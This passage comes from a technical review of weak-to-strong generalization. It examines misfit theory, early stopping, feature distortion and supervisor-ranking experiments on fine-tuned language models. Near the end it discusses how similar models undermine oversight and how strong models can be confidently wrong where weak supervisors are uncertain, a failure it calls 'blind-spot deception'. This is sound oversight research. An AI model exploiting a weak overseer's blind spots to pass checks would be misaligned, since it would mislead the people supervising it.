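Researchers can measure overlap between any two models, even if their feature spaces differ, because the theory defines it through correlations between the models' features on the same inputs. Xue and colleagues similarly handle different feature spaces by computing both models' kernel matrices on the same inputs. They report that their measure correlates strongly with student performance, including for 150 small transformers. But their measure concerns what the supervisor fails to learn, so this result doesn't test whether lower overlap reduces copied noise.

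### When the two models see different data

In all of these tests, the supervisor's examples, the student's examples and the test examples come from the same dataset. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what happens when the mix of inputs changes. In its example, most cows are pictured in pastures and most camels in deserts, but a minority of pictures show the animals against unusual backgrounds.

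Both models can express the target, and the student's features depend less on the background. If the minority share is the same in the supervisor's labeled data and the student's unlabeled data, enough weak labels always produce a gain. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited weak labels, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

This is consistent with Theorem 1, which guarantees a gain only on the same mix of inputs that the student trained on. The theorem's conditions all hold for a linear student with unlimited data and a realizable target, so any failure must appear on a different mix, such as a test set with equal numbers of usual and unusual backgrounds.

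Liu and colleagues report that experiments on several image benchmarks agree with their theory. When the shares differed widely, the researchers could improve the student by retraining it on the examples it was most confident about, without knowing each example's group.

### Direction and amount

As the misfit theory predicts, a larger misfit usually went with a larger gain when the student had the better features. The predicted size of the gain was accurate only in simulations and after researchers replaced the target with one the student could express. On real labels, the misfit overestimated the gain, so it isn't a reliable minimum even when a user is confident that the student has improved.

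On real images, label noise and the number of labels had effects in the direction that the theory of noise predicts, but only the simulations confirmed the predicted sizes of those effects. The prediction that less overlap leads to a larger gain still needs to be tested on real models, with overlap measured on shared inputs and the supervisors' accuracy held constant.

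## Tests on fully fine-tuned language models

A linear head on frozen features often can't reproduce its supervisor's labels, but a fully fine-tuned large language model usually can. If such a model were trained to convergence on unlimited weak labels, it would match its supervisor on every input, leaving no misfit and no gain. Any gain therefore depends on limited labels, early stopping or regularization preventing the student from matching its supervisor completely.

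A large model can fit every training label without reaching that limit, because it can still disagree with its supervisor on new inputs, as in the benign overfitting that Xue and colleagues describe. Many settings of the weights fit the same labels, and which one the student reaches depends on its pretrained starting point and the path of training.

### When the student is most accurate

The 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues stayed far from the limit. Their students made two passes through the data on language tasks, five on chess puzzles and one on reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot responses people prefer. Even so, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse. On reward modeling, the decline began well before the end of the single pass. No example had been repeated, so memorization is an unlikely cause. The students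 were probably learning general patterns in their supervisors' mistakes.

On language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy was highest gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping based on accuracy on held-out weak labels. On reward modeling, stopping at the best point raised the PGR by about 5 points. These figures may be slightly too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true value.

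This fits the theories of early stopping, in which the student learns the target faster than it learns the errors. A practical weakness is that the researchers needed true labels to find the best moment to stop. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because the reward modeling students trained without it and still usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

The misfit theorem also requires the student to exactly minimize its loss on the weak labels. In practice, a student can do better with a different objective. Burns and colleagues' confidence loss trains the student toward a mixture of the supervisor's probability and the student's current answer, rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the weight on their own answers rises to 75%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly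 hurt smaller students.

### Agreement and gain

For tasks with two possible answers, arithmetic links agreement to the gain in accuracy. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of inputs, the student is right on 70%, and they agree on 80%. On the remaining 20%, exactly one of them is right. Since the student is 10 points more accurate overall, these disagreements must consist of 15% of all inputs where the student is right and 5% where the supervisor is right. The supervisor is wrong on 40% of inputs, so the student has corrected its errors on 15% of inputs and copied them on the other 25%.

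In general, the gain equals the disagreement minus twice the share of inputs on which the student changes a right answer to a wrong one. The gain therefore can't exceed the disagreement, while the misfit inequality requires it to be at least as large as the misfit. With hard yes-or-no answers, both can hold only if the student never spoils a right answer, which is too much to expect of a real model.

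Burns and colleagues found that the student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. In those cases, the student must have copied the supervisor's errors on a share of examples at least as large as the gap between the two. With the confidence loss, agreement sometimes fell below the student's own accuracy. On a two-answer task, this can happen only if the student corrects more than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

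Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, although they had more capacity to copy them. The paper describes these students as trained without early stopping, but its appendix says the runs on language tasks stopped early, based on held-out weak labels. Early stopping probably doesn't explain the trend, because students' agreement with their supervisors also fell with student size on chess and reward modeling, where the researchers didn't use it.

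### Making errors easier to copy

If representation theories are right, equally accurate supervisors should produce very different students, depending on how easily the students can copy their errors. Burns and colleagues first tested this with linear probes. They extracted features of science questions from a mid-sized model, trained supervisors on only some of them, and gave the students all of them. The students could copy these supervisors perfectly and improved on them very little. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random to reach the same accuracy, the students became much more accurate than their labels.

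A third version combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. Students recovered roughly the accuracy that supervisor had before the flips. They removed the random noise and kept the errors that their features could express, as the theory of linear heads predicts.

With full fine-tuning, the researchers again compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of errors. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on examples that were especially hard or easy for a student trained on true labels. The results varied widely. Students learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

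In another test, the researchers added to every prompt a sentence giving the supervisor's answer as an opinion. The model could then copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

This is strong evidence that the ease of copying matters in fully fine-tuned models. In the linear theory, adding the supervisor's output to the student's features would also remove the gain. But these students could probably have expressed the errors without the extra sentence, given enough training, and the sentence made the errors quicker to learn. The result therefore supports the version of the theory in which features determine what a student learns first more than the version in which they determine what it can express.

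Adding random noise to real weak labels made students imitate them less closely, but didn't make the students more accurate. The linear theory predicts this, because unrelated noise adds equally to the misfit and to the error of the labels, so the student's error stays about the same. Rewarding students for answering rephrased inputs consistently also brought no improvement on a selection of language tasks, although under the theory of Lang and colleagues such consistency should help students correct mistakes. The pretrained students may already have treated paraphrases alike.

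### Do the features stay fixed?

Burns and colleagues found similar trends in linear probes and fully fine-tuned models, although full fine-tuning gave better results. Similar trends don't establish a common mechanism, however. The main theoretical reason to expect one is the kernel regime, in which the model's output is approximately

output(x; θ) ≈ output(x; θ₀) + gradient(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the vector of pretrained weights and θ is the vector of fine-tuned weights. The change in the weights acts as a linear head on the gradient features, so if the approximation holds, full fine-tuning meets both the fixed-feature and convexity conditions.

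Xue and colleagues cite *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi and colleagues, 2023) for the claim that language model fine-tuning largely operates in this regime.

Even if the claim is right, it supports the theory less than it seems to. There are as many gradient features as weights, so a model with 7 billion weights has 7 billion features and perhaps a few thousand weak labels. Although the student's class is convex, a linear head on that many features can fit almost any set of training labels, including the weak supervisor's errors. The relevant theories are then those of early stopping and benign overfitting, in which the student learns some features faster or more strongly than others.

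*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* gives reasons to doubt that the features stay fixed during full fine-tuning. Its theory uses a two-layer linear model. In a small case, suppose the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂ and the target is 2(x₁ + x₂), but x₂ is 0 in every training input. A linear probe learns to multiply the feature by 2, which is correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning also changes the feature, but only the weight on x₁, because the gradient for the weight on x₂ is zero whenever x₂ is 0.

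If the head's weight starts at 0 and training takes very small steps, the weight ends at about 1.25 and the feature becomes 1.6x₁ + x₂. The output is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ isn't 0. The kernel approximation at the starting point predicts the linear probe's answer instead, so it fails in this example.

The paper also reports this distortion in real image models. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar kinds of images, compared with 83% for linear probes. On images from a different distribution, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probes averaged 66%. Training a probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model changed the features 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning alone, and improved accuracy on both kinds of images.

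It isn't clear how much this matters for weak-to-strong training. Burns and colleagues tried the same two-step method on their students and found no improvement. They also found none from low-rank updates, which restrict how each layer can change, and no significant improvement from stronger penalties on the weights. If students gained because their pretrained features stayed intact, these methods should have helped. But the researchers didn't tune the methods thoroughly. Their students also faced the same kinds of inputs in training and testing, so any distortion may have done little harm.

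They also measured how the students' final features changed. The table gives average accuracy on a subset of the language tasks.

| Training of the strong model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe with true labels on the original features | 72% |
| Full fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with true labels | 78% |
| Full fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

Training on weak labels therefore closed 60% of the gap between a probe and full fine-tuning on true labels. Some improvement is expected, because a fine-tuned model's output is a linear function of its final features, so a new probe can recover whatever the student has learned. But the new probe also did noticeably better than the weakly trained student, which means the student's features contained correct information that its head didn't use.

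The final features clearly changed, so theorems about linear heads on frozen final features don't apply to these students. The students could still be in the kernel regime, which concerns the gradient features and allows small changes in every layer to add up to a large change in the output.

### What the pretrained features still predict

Even if fine-tuning changes the features, the pretrained ones may still largely determine what the model learns. This claim is weaker than the claim that features stay fixed, but it would be enough for some purposes. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) provides evidence for it from 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

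They gave existing facts arbitrary new labels. For example, they might label every place in Europe "crab" and every place in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on some of the places, without explaining the rule, and tested whether the model gave the right animal for the others. They repeated this for 70 relations, including where a company is headquartered and the official language of a town's country.

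Before fine-tuning, they also measured how well a linear probe could read the original answers from the model's features. Within each model, probe accuracy above a simple baseline correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on new examples after fine-tuning. The correlation remained 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training examples. Recall alone correlated at only 0.63 to 0.74.

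Every model fitted its training examples perfectly, so limited capacity doesn't explain these differences. The models' mistakes also partly followed the pretrained features. For 21.5% of errors, the wrong answer was among the probe's top three predictions, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors.

This supports the idea that a fully fine-tuned model generalizes along patterns that are already easy to read from its features. By the same reasoning, a student should not generalize from supervisor errors that follow no such pattern, even if it memorizes them during training. But Mehri and Schütze used correct labels and no weak supervisor, so they didn't test this prediction. They also didn't measure whether the features stayed fixed.

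### Realizability, convexity and the loss

The probe results suggest that realizability fails for frozen final features, since even probes trained on true labels reached only 72%. When all weights are trained, the student can probably express something much closer to the target, but it can also express the supervisor's errors more easily. Realizability in this broad sense is therefore little help in predicting which of the two it will learn.

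Preparing the features better can help the student learn the target. Before training the student on weak labels for reward modeling, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing it which responses people preferred. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the comparison model trained on true labels the same preparation. When they also stopped training at the best moment, the PGR reached about 30% to 40%.

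There is little evidence on whether the theory needs convexity. Gain matched misfit in Charikar and colleagues' non-convex simulations, but this is weak evidence that the match would hold under full fine-tuning. The simulations kept the features frozen, and undoing the tanh or sigmoid on a head's output turns the student back into a linear head, so they depart from convexity much less than training every weight does.

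The theorem for classification also requires reverse KL, but in the main experiments on fully fine-tuned language models, Burns and colleagues and Xue and colleagues trained the students with ordinary cross-entropy. The students' gains show that improvement doesn't require reverse KL, but they can't confirm a theorem that assumes it.

### Ranking supervisors by their representations

Xue and colleagues tested whether their label-free measure, ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, predicts which supervisor will produce the best student. A smaller value should mean a better supervisor for that student.

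They ran three sets of experiments, each with one student and many supervisors.

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three properties of molecules | Head only |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgments | Head only |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews and commonsense reading comprehension | All |

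The researchers fully fine-tuned 29 of the paper's 52 language models, and only one of those 29 was a student. The 150 transformers had three widths and were pretrained for 1 to 50 passes.

For the first two sets, the researchers used the models' final-layer features. For Qwen-7B and its supervisors, they used activations from all layers of the pretrained models and kept the coordinates that varied most across inputs. They chose this method partly because final-layer features gave worse results. It is a practical shortcut, as the kernel-regime argument calls for gradient features instead.

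In all three sets, supervisors with a lower value of the measure tended to produce students with lower error. The measure also predicted differences in student error that model size did not. On the molecular tasks, some supervisors with 64 features produced better students than some with 128, probably because the smaller supervisors had trained for longer. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, the measure predicted student error well, but the number of activations and the number of important activations did not.

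The test on fully fine-tuned models still uses true labels to choose the measure's settings, which control how many coordinates to keep and how strongly to regularize each model. For Qwen-7B, the researchers tried 98 combinations on each dataset and reported the one that best matched the students' errors, which are measured against true labels. With only 28 supervisors, the best of 98 may look strong partly by luck. But even the worst combinations had a rank correlation of about 0.6, so tuning can't account for the whole relationship.

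More seriously, the measure may mainly identify good supervisors. A supervisor that can learn more patterns scores lower on the measure, and its labels are also likely to be more accurate. Xue and colleagues compared their measure with model size and dimension, but comparing it with the supervisors' accuracy would have been more informative. The measure would have to predict student error among equally accurate supervisors to show that the interaction between the two representations matters.

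The experiments also measure the student's error, not its gain. As in the earlier example with overlaps of 10 and 90, a more capable supervisor can produce a better student but a smaller gain. So the correlation doesn't contradict the idea that dissimilar supervisors lead to larger gains.

### Similar models and shared mistakes

Dong and colleagues' theory predicts that students gain less from supervisors that resemble them. If that is right, weak supervision could become less useful as capable models become more alike.

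*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models are more alike. The researchers grouped open language models by capability and measured the similarity within each group, which rose with capability on two sets of difficult questions. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the trend wasn't specific to any subject.

Shared mistakes reduce how much a strong model can gain by combining its supervisor's knowledge with its own. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the strong model could answer 80% correctly by itself. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 94% of questions. If the supervisor is wrong wherever the strong model is, at least one is right on only 80%. A student that combined their knowledge perfectly, which real training won't do, would score 14 points higher in the first case.

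This evidence is indirect. The trend concerns models of similar capability, whereas a weak supervisor and a strong student differ in capability by design. Similar answers also don't imply overlapping features, because two models can reach the same answer using different features.

### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

Even when a student improves on its supervisor on average, it can make new, confident mistakes on questions where the supervisor was uncertain. Suppose a supervisor gives a probability of 0.5 on each of ten questions. The student gives 0.95 to the right answer on eight of them and 0.95 to the wrong answer on the other two. The mean squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.18, but someone who relies on the student's confidence would be misled on two questions where the supervisor's probabilities indicated doubt.

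In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), Osooli, Batool and colleagues studied errors of this kind, which they call blind-spot deception. The term means that the strong model is confidently wrong where the weak model is uncertain, and doesn't imply intent to deceive. They used misfit theory to derive an upper bound on the strong model's error, then examined the bound's components in four training pipelines. The pipelines included supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and the data came from two collections of preferences about chatbot responses.

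Osooli and colleagues found that the strong model's variance had the strongest association with these errors among the quantities they studied. The covariance between the two models added some information, but less. They suggest using the strong model's variance as an early warning.

The association may arise partly because a model that often gives extreme confidence scores can have a high variance and also has more opportunities to be confidently wrong. An early warning would need to distinguish models that are confidently wrong from those that are confidently right. Still, the result identifies a risk that both misfit and PGR can hide, because each averages over all inputs.

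### The assumptions under full fine-tuning

| Assumption | Does it hold? | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The student can't express some of the supervisor's errors | Usually not, given enough labels and training | The gain depends on learning speeds, limited data and when training stops |
| The features stay fixed | Final-layer features change; whether gradient features do is disputed | Overlap measured before training may not describe the trained student |
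| The student's class is convex | Not in general, but approximately in the kernel regime | Misfit no longer guarantees a minimum gain |
| The student minimizes the weak-label loss exactly | No, training usually ends after a few passes | The theorem doesn't apply, but the student is often more accurate |
| The student can express the target | Not with linear heads on frozen final features; more plausible with all weights free | Misfit can overstate the gain, and the student can do worse than its supervisor |
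| Training uses reverse KL | Not in the main experiments | The size of the misfit no longer sets a minimum gain, though gains still occur |
| The supervisor's errors are unrelated to the student's features | Only partly, since students copy many errors | More weak labels don't remove the shared errors |
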